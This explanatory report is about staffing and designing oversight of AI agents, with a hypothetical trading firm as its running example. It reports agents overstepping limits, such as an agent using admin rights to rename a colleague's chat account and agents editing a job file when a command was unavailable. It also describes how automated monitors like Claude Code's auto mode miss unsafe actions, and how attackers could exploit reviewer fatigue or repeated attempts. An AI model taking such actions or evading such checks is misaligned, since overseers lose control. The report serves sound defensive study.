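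Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Two members later sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it had failed to review claims fairly and thoroughly, The Hospitalist reported. ProPublica's account relies on internal documents and former employees, some of them anonymous. But if the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctors' signatures added no medical judgement to the algorithm's output.

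For an AI agent, the equivalent would be an approval log with a person's name beside every action. The log would satisfy a rule that a human must approve each trade, but the load ratio would show that the reviews could not all have been careful, because nobody could carefully review 3,000 trades in a day.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded tests

A seeded test checks how good a reviewer is by harmlessly placing a known bad item among the real ones. Real bad trades can't show this because there are too few of them, and the firm may never learn about the ones the reviewer missed. Anthropic's trial gave each person one seeded test.

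Airports have routinely tested their screeners with planted threats for years. Threat image projection software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or other prohibited item to the scans of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. When screeners suspect something, they press a button and immediately learn whether the item was a test. The system records the catch rate, also called the hit rate.

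Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. That matters because screeners in an earlier study thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, which raised the worry that the tests measured people's ability to spot a bad fake.

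The trading firm could run its own version as follows:

1. Write bad orders of the kinds that it fears most, such as a sale instead of a purchase, a quantity with an extra zero, a price that is an hour old or a breach of a client's instructions.
2. Mark each one in the harness so that it can never reach the market, whatever the reviewer decides.
3. Put the orders into the normal queue at random times, including the last hour of the session, with the same layout and supporting records as real trades.
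4. Record the decision and the time it took, then tell the reviewer that it was a test.
5. Have a second person check the real trades that the reviewer refused, to estimate the false-alarm rate.

Reviewers should know that the tests exist, as airport screeners do, but not when to expect them. If 3% of a reviewer's 100 daily cases are tests, those three tests take 9 minutes a day.

Catch rates and false-alarm rates need to appear together because a reviewer can raise both simply by refusing more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, separates this willingness to refuse from the ability to tell good items from bad. A common measure of the ability is:

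d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the pooled results give a d′ of about 1.3 for the short description and 1.8 for the linked evidence. People who saw the linked evidence were therefore better at telling the requests apart, and also more inclined to refuse them. Because d′ relies on assumptions that Buser considers doubtful for X-ray searches, the firm should also report the two underlying rates.

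### How many tests are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted trades. The estimated catch rate is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 91%. If the true catch rate were at the lower end, the reviewer would catch 15 or more only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, catching 15 or fewer would be equally unlikely. The firm can't yet tell whether the reviewer misses almost half of the bad trades or fewer than one in ten.

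If the reviewer catches 75 of 100, the estimate is still 75%, but the interval narrows to about 65% to 83%. At three tests a day, 20 tests take seven working days and 100 take almost seven weeks. The firm can assess the whole team faster by combining results. Three reviewers would complete 100 tests in 12 working days, though a good average could hide one weak reviewer.

Comparing individuals fairly takes even more tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the tests were hard enough for screeners to miss more than 10% on average. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a result has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction,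 gives the necessary increase in the number of tests:

k = r₂(1 − r₁) ÷ [r₁(1 − r₂)]

In this formula, r₁ is the current reliability, r₂ is the desired reliability and k is the factor by which to multiply the number of tests. Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.8 takes about 170 tests per person, and raising it to 0.9 takes about 390. At three tests a day, 390 would take six months. The exact figures would differ at the trading firm because they depend on how much its reviewers vary, but a manager should clearly not discipline someone over a bad week.

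Seeded tests may also make reviewers look better than they are. If one real escalated trade in 500 is bad, adding tests at 3% makes bad trades about 16 times as common, and people find common things more easily. The firm can limit this effect by testing less often and taking longer to collect enough results. For this reason, Evans and colleagues spread their 100 planted mammograms over nine months. They suggested that hospitals could make such tests a regular part of quality control.

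Airports hope that the extra targets will also keep screeners alert, but evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which explores a similar remedy, describes the tendency to miss rare targets as particularly stubborn. The trading firm should use seeded tests to measure its reviewers' performance, without relying on them to improve attention.

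### Warning signs between tests

Because seeded tests take weeks to produce a precise result, the firm also needs measures it can check daily. The most useful is the time spent on each approval, which the harness can record automatically. A review that should take 3 minutes but took 8 seconds was almost certainly not careful. The firm should look at the spread of times as well as the average, because 90 approvals of 10 seconds each and 10 left open for 28.5 minutes each while the reviewer did something else would also average 3 minutes.

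Near-total approval is hard to interpret because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of escalated trades if only 1% were bad. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts behind its 97% figure were probably for safe commands. To judge a long run of approvals, the firm needs an independent estimate of how many trades deserve refusal, for example by having a second reviewer re-examine a sample. If 3% deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would still approve 100 in a row about one time in 20. If 1% do, that would happen more than a third of the time.

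Other, more specific signs are that reviewers may approve trades in batches or without opening the record of what the agent read. They may refuse trades in the morning but almost never in the afternoon. They may also approve trades faster whenever the queue grows, which suggests that its length determines how quickly they review.

Any of these is a reason to run more seeded tests at the times and on the kinds of trade concerned. The firm should also work out the load ratio for the same hours. A reviewer who receives 40 trades in an hour has 90 seconds for each. Careful review takes three minutes, so a reprimand would not enable the reviewer to check every trade carefully.

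## Reducing what has to reach a person

The trading firm's ten agents send 120 trades a session to a person for approval and raise 180 alerts. Reviewing all 300 carefully would take 15 hours, and one reviewer has 5 usable hours a day. Before hiring more reviewers, the firm can try to make some of these reviews unnecessary.

An organization can reduce what has to reach a person by taking powers away from agents, setting hard limits, running agents in a sandbox, approving a plan instead of each step, or using an automated reviewer. These methods are listed roughly from most to least reliable. Plan approval and automated review come last because a person or a model has to judge whether something is acceptable, and may judge wrongly. The other methods work the same way however convincing the agent's reasons are.

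### Taking powers away

An agent can't misuse access it doesn't have. The firm has to remove the access in the brokerage account or database itself, because a model can misread or ignore an instruction not to use it. "Least privilege", the security term for giving a system only the access its task requires, is the first of ten principles for managing agents in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), a companion report to that year's Singapore Consensus on AI safety research.

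Developers already rely heavily on such restrictions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of practitioners responsible for 86 deployed systems. One team's agents investigate faults in a live service and write reports for engineers, but cannot change the service. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the person using it.

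Unneeded access can turn a small misunderstanding into a change that affects other people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague in a simulated software company, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent had an administrator's account on the company chat. It renamed that account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. An ordinary account would not normally have given it access to the user management page.

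Removing a tool doesn't always stop an agent from getting the same result another way. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks such as cancelling an old computing job. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs instead. The trading firm would also have to check every way to reach a result. An agent without permission to buy options might still be able to buy a fund that holds them.

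Each agent sends 12 trades for approval, including 3 in thinly traded shares and 2 in a type of security new to the agent. If the firm bars agents from making either kind of trade, approvals fall from 12 to 7 per agent, or from 120 to 70 in total. But a person then has to place any of the 50 barred trades that the firm still wants. If placing a trade takes 5 minutes and reviewing one takes 3, the firm saves time only if it skips more than 20 of the 50.

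### Hard limits and the market access rule

A hard limit is a number that the software checks before each action, refusing any action that would exceed it. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires such limits of any broker that trades directly on an exchange or gives customers access to one. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

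- orders that would take a customer or the broker past a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- orders outside appropriate limits on price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The rule lets the broker set the numbers. But it requires that surveillance staff receive reports of trades immediately, that the broker review its controls at least once a year, and that the chief executive certify them annually.

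The broker must also keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control". The drafters wanted to stop a broker from leaving its limits to somebody else, but the requirement suits agents well, because an agent that can edit the file holding its limits can raise them. The trading firm should therefore keep that file where the agent cannot edit it.

### Knight Capital

In 2012, the US broker Knight Capital showed what can happen when a limit exists but doesn't stop anything. On 1 August, a failed software deployment sent about four million unintended orders into the market while the firm was trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). In 45 minutes it traded more than 397 million shares. The loss of more than $460 million pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s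 massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported.

Knight had capital thresholds and a tool that monitored its risk. But it had not connected the tool to order entry, so crossing a threshold did not block orders, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a case summary for law students. Orders kept going out while the technology staff looked for the fault.

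Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent a group of Knight's staff 97 automated emails that identified an error in its order-routing software, according to the SEC. Nobody acted on them that day. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, so nobody was required to read them quickly or stop trading in response. The trading firm's 180 daily alerts could also go unanswered unless each has a named recipient, a deadline, and an automatic action if the recipient doesn't respond in time.

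Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so even a prompt response might have been too slow. A supervisor who needed 4.5 minutes to notice, understand and stop the problem, as at the trading firm, would have acted after a loss of about $46 million. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* draws a similar lesson, that brokers need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

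The European Union writes that duty into its rules on algorithmic trading. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, has applied since 2018 and requires investment firms to monitor their trading algorithms in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event. Firms must have a kill switch to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. They must also count how often a strategy has run and automatically disable it after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

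The automatic stop matters most for a fault like Knight's. At Knight's average rate, it would have sent about 7,400 more orders in the five seconds before an alert appeared. A kill switch cancels only orders that have not been filled, so Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought.

### Setting the trading agents' limits

The trading firm gives each of its agents the following limits, all enforced by the harness.

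| What the firm limits | Limit per agent | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one trade | $250,000 | The harness refuses the order |
| Total exposure | $1 million in one sector, $2 million overall | The harness refuses orders that would increase it further |
| Pace | 10 trades in a minute, 120 in an hour | The agent stops until a named person restarts it |
| Loss since the opening | $50,000 | The agent may only reduce its holdings |

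The size limit mainly guards against gross errors, such as a $50,000 order with an extra zero. Trades between $100,000 and $250,000 still go to a person. A hard limit of $100,000 would eliminate those reviews, but the agent could split a $150,000 order into two of $75,000. Each would raise an alert, so the firm would have two alerts to review instead of one approval.

The limits also have to work together. Without a cap on total exposure, an agent could commit $12 million in an hour by making 120 trades of $100,000, each small enough to avoid approval and together just within the hourly limit. If an agent began repeating an order every second, the hourly limit alone would stop it only after two minutes, while the per-minute limit would stop it after ten seconds.

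A tighter loss limit gives more protection but causes more needless stops. Suppose an agent holds $1 million of one share all session, and the standard deviation of the share's price change over a session is 2%. If price changes are random and normally distributed, the chance that the loss reaches a limit at some point during the session is about twice the chance that it exceeds the limit at the close. Ordinary price movements would therefore stop the agent in nearly a third of sessions with a $20,000 limit, and in about one in 80 with a $50,000 limit. Neither limit guarantees a maximum loss, since a sudden price jump can push the loss past it before the agent stops.

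With these limits in place, the harness refuses the two trades per agent that would have taken exposure past a limit, instead of sending them to a person. The firm can also leave the seven alerts per agent about rising exposure, unusual pace and long runs to audit, because the agent now stops automatically before the worst outcomes. Each agent is left with 5 approvals and 11 alerts. For ten agents, this cuts the number of reviews from 300 to 160 and the careful work they require from 15 hours to 8.

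Some of the refused trades would have been good, and managers will want to raise a limit on a busy day. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page of guidance for brokers, covers documenting the reasons for any adjustment and making sure that temporary changes are reversed. If nobody reverses them, a limit raised for one afternoon could stay in place for months.

Firms can also weaken their limits without changing the numbers. Problems FINRA has described include leaving certain types of order out of the price checks, setting thresholds at unreasonable levels, and relying on a vendor's controls without understanding how they work. No limit can catch a bad trade that falls within it. If the agent sells $15,000 of a client's shares when it should have bought them, the trade is still within every limit in the table.

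### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an environment that keeps an agent from reaching anything outside it. A coding agent, for example, might be able to change a copy of a project but not access the internet or the rest of the computer. It can then run hundreds of commands without approval, because mistakes damage only the copy. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, though this doesn't measure any change in harm.

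A sandbox cannot limit the damage from faulty code once a developer copies that code into a live system. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed therefore run automated checks on the agent's output before it enters production.

Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users must configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. A user who keeps adding exceptions ends up with a sandbox that barely restricts the agent.

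The trading firm can build one by sending an agent's orders to a simulated exchange that uses real prices. This is a good way to try out a new model version, since even a disastrous session loses no money and needs no approvals. But the simulation can't fully show how the market would react to the agent's orders. It also doesn't reduce the 160 remaining reviews, because those are for trades the firm wants to make for real.

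### Approving a plan

A reviewer can approve several actions at once if the agent first sets them out in a plan. The trading firm's plans include an acceptable price range as well as the limits on amount, order size and time described earlier. The harness sends only the orders that don't fit the plan to a person for review.

Suppose each agent's plan for the day covers its five remaining large trades and six of its 11 alerts. If a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each plan, ten plans take 100 minutes. The other five alerts per agent take 150 minutes. The total is 4 hours 10 minutes, about half the previous 8 hours. The reviewer can also read the plans before the market opens, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

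Plans also seem to get more attention than individual steps, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject permission prompts. But a careless approval does more damage when it covers 11 trades. A plan can also go out of date. If bad news about the company arrives at 11 a.m., the reviewer's decision from before the opening is based on outdated facts. The price range helps because the harness can suspend the plan when the price leaves it.

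Some evidence suggests that errors begin early enough for a check on the plan to be useful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In half of the runs, the error occurred in the first 18% of the steps. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough to fix only 35 runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

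However, only 37 of the 95 errors arose while setting up the task or choosing what to do. The other 58 came later, for example while carrying out a step or interpreting its result, and a reviewer approving the plan would not have seen them. In the example of the renamed account, a plan to "ask Alex Turner for the location" would have looked reasonable. The study also looked only at failures, and an AI model labelled the errors, so the proportions are approximate.

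For this reason, many developers make agents return to a person after a few steps. Pan and colleagues found that, of the 60 deployed agents for which they had an answer, 47% run for fewer than five steps before a person intervenes. Their interviews suggest this is deliberate. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely, mainly to keep control and make the results more reliable.

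Those figures date from 2025 and come mostly from practitioners the researchers could reach through their own networks, so Pan and colleagues advise against treating them as fixed measures of how common each practice is. Short runs suit some jobs better than others. The trading agent makes about 20 tool calls per trade. If each call counted as a step, a ten-step limit would stop the agent twice during every trade, or 600 times a session.

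### How auto mode decides

Software can check an action against a limit, but it can't check by arithmetic whether the user would have wanted it. Automated reviewers try to answer that question with a second AI model. The best documented is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic describes as working like this:

1. When the agent reads outside material, such as a web page or the output of a command, a separate program scans it for attempts to hijack the agent. If it finds one, it adds a warning.
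2. When the agent proposes an action, the harness immediately allows anything that changes nothing, such as reading a file. It also follows narrow permission rules that the user has set, but ignores rules broad enough to allow almost any code to run.
3. The harness allows edits to files inside the project too, on the grounds that developers can inspect and reverse them through version control.
4. Most other actions, including commands and requests to outside services, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each one. It starts with a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
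5. If the quick check flags an action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
6. The agent receives the reason for any block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running where it can't ask anyone, it stops.

The classifier applies more than twenty default rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. By default, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

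To make that judgement, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its earlier actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. This means the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent proposes cancelling a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or invented it.

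An automated reviewer for trades would have the same difficulty with prices. It could not tell that an order was based on an hour-old price unless the harness gave it the current price directly from the exchange.

Adding the slower check to the quick one reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of acceptable actions, and the two together would have blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the share of harmful actions allowed rose from 6.6% with the quick check alone to 17% with both. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the 17% runs from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

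Anthropic has made auto mode the default for more users over time. It did so for individual and team plans in August 2026, and version 2.1.283 extended the default to interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's own settings file can't turn auto mode on, so downloading someone else's project can't change who approves the agent's actions. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The safety figures it published cover only Claude Code.

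### Anthropic's evidence from real sessions and attacks

Besides its trial with 1,053 testers, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took a serious harmful action, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested.

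These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so the ranking could reverse across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the risk of their work. A model scored the sessions, and any errors it made more often with one kind would distort the comparison.

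Tests with planted attacks avoid some of these problems because the researchers know which actions are harmful. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never been given. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

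That combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to make its improvements. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, which are a fairer test, the new version caught about half of those previously missed, but missed about 2% of those previously caught. The improvement therefore seems real, though the published account is Anthropic's own and doesn't include what happened to false alarms.

Anthropic also paid another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in outside material to take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, when Anthropic's latest models ran with no permission checks, so the automated reviewer had little to prevent. The effect of an automated reviewer is clearer in the results for OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol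 succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's own reviewer.

### An independent test with very different results

Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed 81.0% of unsafe actions on AmPermBench, their benchmark of 128 requests for routine computer maintenance, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. The user's purpose is clear, but the wording often leaves it unclear exactly what the agent may touch. Similar items belonging to other people are close to the ones it may change.

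Claude Code attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unsafe, meaning they went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the unsafe actions and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8%).

| Actions that changed something | Unsafe actions | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
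| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

This result is 64 percentage points higher than Anthropic's 17%. About 11 of those points come from edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a classifier check. That design makes sense for code, but some of the benchmark's files recorded the state of jobs and stored data, so editing them had real effects. The gap is still 53 points when only the actions that the classifier checked are counted.

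Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 examples were mistakes from its employees' normal work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They stress that the two rates are not directly comparable and that theirs does not estimate performance in ordinary use. The commands in Anthropic's trial with paid testers were easier still to recognise, because all were clearly dangerous.

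The results may also depend on the software version, since Ji and colleagues tested auto mode in April 2026, before the changes Anthropic announced in August. They used only one agent model and ran each request once. They used another model to judge the actions, although a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Even if all six disputed labels were wrong, the miss rate would change by less than 1.5 percentage points.

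A firm therefore can't take a single catch rate for an automated reviewer from a published test. Suppose 10 of the trading firm's 3,000 daily trades are bad. A reviewer with the rates from Anthropic's own tests would catch about eight of them and hold up 12 good trades. One with the overall rates from AmPermBench would catch two and hold up about 590 good trades. Neither set of rates comes from trading, so the firm should run seeded tests on its automated reviewer as well as on its staff. Those tests should include both obvious errors and ambiguous instructions, such as "reduce our risk in chip makers".

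### The dispute over automated approval

Anthropic's argument for auto mode is that a reviewer that misses some harmful actions can still be safer than a person who approves nearly every prompt, switches the prompts off or writes permission rules so broad that little remains to approve. Auto mode also saves time. Anthropic says that users at its business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. (They may have been more productive anyway, and more pull requests need not mean more useful work.)

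Willison points out that auto mode still failed to stop 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. He worries more about prompt injection than accidents, because an attacker is looking for whatever the classifier misses. He described one kind of attack that he doubted any version could stop. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

A check that works only most of the time is weaker against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker would get through at least once 20% of the time with three attempts and 52% of the time with ten. Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only illustrative. The return to manual approval after three blocks in a row limits repeated attempts within a session, but not across many sessions or users. A limit on trade size doesn't have this weakness,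 because it blocks every oversized order.

The two sides disagree less about actions with serious consequences. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Ji and colleagues found that in the higher-risk half of their tasks, auto mode blocked 35% of safe actions and missed 75% of unsafe ones. They suggest that the software could ask the user to confirm high-risk actions instead of refusing them outright.

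People in Anthropic's trial missed far more than the classifier did, which is an objection to having people review high-impact actions. But the argument for human review of those actions assumes that removing agents' powers, setting hard limits and approving plans have already cut the number of cases enough for a reviewer to spend several minutes on each with the full record.

At the trading firm, the automated reviewer can examine all 3,000 trades and block any of them, but it can't approve a trade that the firm's thresholds reserve for a person. It therefore checks thousands of trades that nobody would otherwise have examined before they took effect, without shortening the queue of trades awaiting a person's approval. It could take over some of the 50 remaining alerts, but only for kinds of trade where seeded tests have shown that it catches at least as much as the firm's own reviewers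 do.

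## Deciding how much to escalate and how many reviewers to staff

Hard limits and plans reduce the number of trades that need human review, but some always remain. The trading firm has to decide how many to escalate and hire enough reviewers to check them in time. It has to make these decisions together, because reviewers who receive too many trades may start approving them without checking.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

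In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) uses a simple model to argue that sending more actions to a person can make an agent less safe. In the model, an automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those that reach a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate, the share of actions that go to a person.

Turan tried the guard on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them deliberately hard to judge. He labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, then gave each possible decision a cost:

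| Correct label | Cost if the guard allows the action | Cost if the guard escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block | 50 | 1 |

Suppose an action is either safe or dangerous enough to block. Escalating it carries a penalty of 1 in both cases, while allowing it carries a penalty of 50 if it is dangerous. Escalation therefore has the lower expected penalty whenever the probability of danger is above 2%. The guard was poor at telling which of these difficult actions were dangerous, so escalating almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. Turan chose the penalty of 50, and a smaller one would have justified fewer escalations.

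It also depends on a reviewer who never makes a mistake. Turan then replaced this perfect reviewer with one who tires:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action, n is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, r is 1 for the first 25 reviews, falls to 0.6 by the 45th, and is 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

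For this reviewer, the safest policy was to escalate 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones still got through. When the guard escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. With a capacity of 50, the safest rate rose to 72%. At that rate, 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the guard escalated everything.

An escalation rate of 64% means 80 reviews, more than three times the capacity of 25. So even in this model, the guard should keep escalating after the reviewer begins to tire, because a tired reviewer still stops some dangerous actions that would go ahead if the guard allowed them.

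Whether extra escalations help depends on how many bad actions they contain. Suppose a reviewer at the trading firm follows Turan's formula with a capacity of 100, and the 100 riskiest trades include 80% of the bad ones. The reviewer stops all of those. Escalating another 40 trades lowers the reviewer's average reliability over the day to 88%, assuming the trades arrive in random order. The firm then catches more bad trades only if the extra 40 include more than half of the remaining bad ones.

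Turan assumes that the reviewer gets steadily worse; he did not measure any human reviewers. He acknowledges that his result follows directly from this assumption. In Anthropic's trial, people stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which supports the direction of the decline but not its shape. They missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

Turan also used three AI personas as reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. This shows that a model's labels change with its instructions, but it doesn't measure how much trained people would disagree.

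A human study would have to vary the escalation rate. Researchers could randomly assign reviewers 50, 100 or 200 cases a day from the same stream of agent actions, with the dangerous ones in random positions. They would count every harmful action that took effect, including those that never reached a reviewer. Turan's conclusion would hold if more harm got through at the highest rate than at the middle one. The study should also test whether breaks help, since the reviewer in Turan's formula never recovers.

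If reviewers tire in this way, an attacker could exploit it by surrounding a malicious action with harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of harmless actions let the malicious action through 40% of the time once the attacker had added 50 harmless ones. With a guard that escalated only 26%, the reviewer did not tire until the attacker had added about 100. The simulation uses the same fatigue formula, so it is not independent evidence for that formula.

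### Escalating the right cases

An agent that can tell when it is likely to be wrong needs less human review than one that can't, even if both make the same number of mistakes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this on 16 AI systems with 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence. The researchers, most of whom work at the company Scale AI, calculated what would happen if answers below a confidence threshold went to a person:

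R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

R, the reliability of the whole arrangement, is the share of cases that end with the right answer. Here c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those answers that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that the reviewer gets right.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6% because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. By the formula above, about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. If the trading firm's agents needed the same rates of review, the firm would have to check 1,176 trades a session with GPT-5.4 and 888 with Sonnet 5, so it would need about three more reviewers with GPT-5.4.

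No person reviewed the cases, however. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, no matter how many cases they received. Sonnet 5's threshold would meet the 76% target if reviewers were right at least 67.7% of the time, but GPT-5.4's would need 80.5%. If reviewers tired under a heavier load, the gap between the two systems would therefore widen. The 76% target is also low for many jobs, and at a target of 85%, every system needed human review of more than 90% of cases.

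Some systems used too few confidence levels for a threshold to work well. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five, and only a threshold that sent everything to review met the target.

The researchers' method for choosing a threshold would also suit other tasks. They chose each threshold using half of the cases, then tested it unchanged on the other half. Only 46% of the thresholds passed this test when the researchers aimed exactly at the target, but 95% passed when they aimed five percentage points above it. The trading firm can use the same method on past trades that its staff have labelled good or bad.

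The firm should apply its thresholds for trade size and total exposure however confident an agent is, rather than rely only on the agent's own doubts. In 72% of the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

### Staffing as a queue

Suppose the firm escalates 5% of its 3,000 trades, or 150 a session. That is close to the 160 that needed a person after it set its hard limits. The escalations arrive at an average of 23 an hour. At 3 minutes each, a reviewer can handle 20 an hour while at the desk.

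One reviewer would fall behind by about three trades every hour. By the close, 20 trades would be waiting, which would take another hour to review. If the market never closed, the queue would grow without limit.

Two reviewers can handle 40 an hour, but some trades still have to wait because they don't arrive at even intervals. Besanson estimates the wait for agents' escalations with a standard result from queueing theory, the Erlang C formula:

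W = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

W is the average wait before a review begins, λ is the number of escalations arriving per hour, μ is the number that one reviewer can handle per hour, and c is the number of reviewers. P is the probability that a new escalation has to wait at all. It depends on utilisation, ρ = λ ÷ (cμ), which is the share of their time at the desk that reviewers spend reviewing:

P = A ÷ (A + B)

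A = aᶜ ÷ [c! × (1 − ρ)]

B = 1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹ ÷ (c − 1)!

Here a is λ ÷ μ, the average number of busy reviewers. With two reviewers, a is 1.15 and ρ is 0.58, so A is 1.57, B is 2.15 and P is 0.42. The average wait is 0.42 ÷ (40 − 23.1) hours, or about 1.5 minutes. A third reviewer reduces it to about 13 seconds.

The next table gives the average wait at other escalation rates.

| Escalation rate | Escalations per session | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
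|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 120 | 36 minutes | 49 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 5% | 150 | Falls behind | 1.5 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 6% | 180 | Falls behind | 2.8 minutes | 22 seconds |
| 7% | 210 | Falls behind | 5.6 minutes | 36 seconds |

With two reviewers, raising the escalation rate from 4% to 7% increases the work by 75% but makes the wait about seven times as long. Besanson therefore argues that a firm can't set its escalation rules independently of its staffing.

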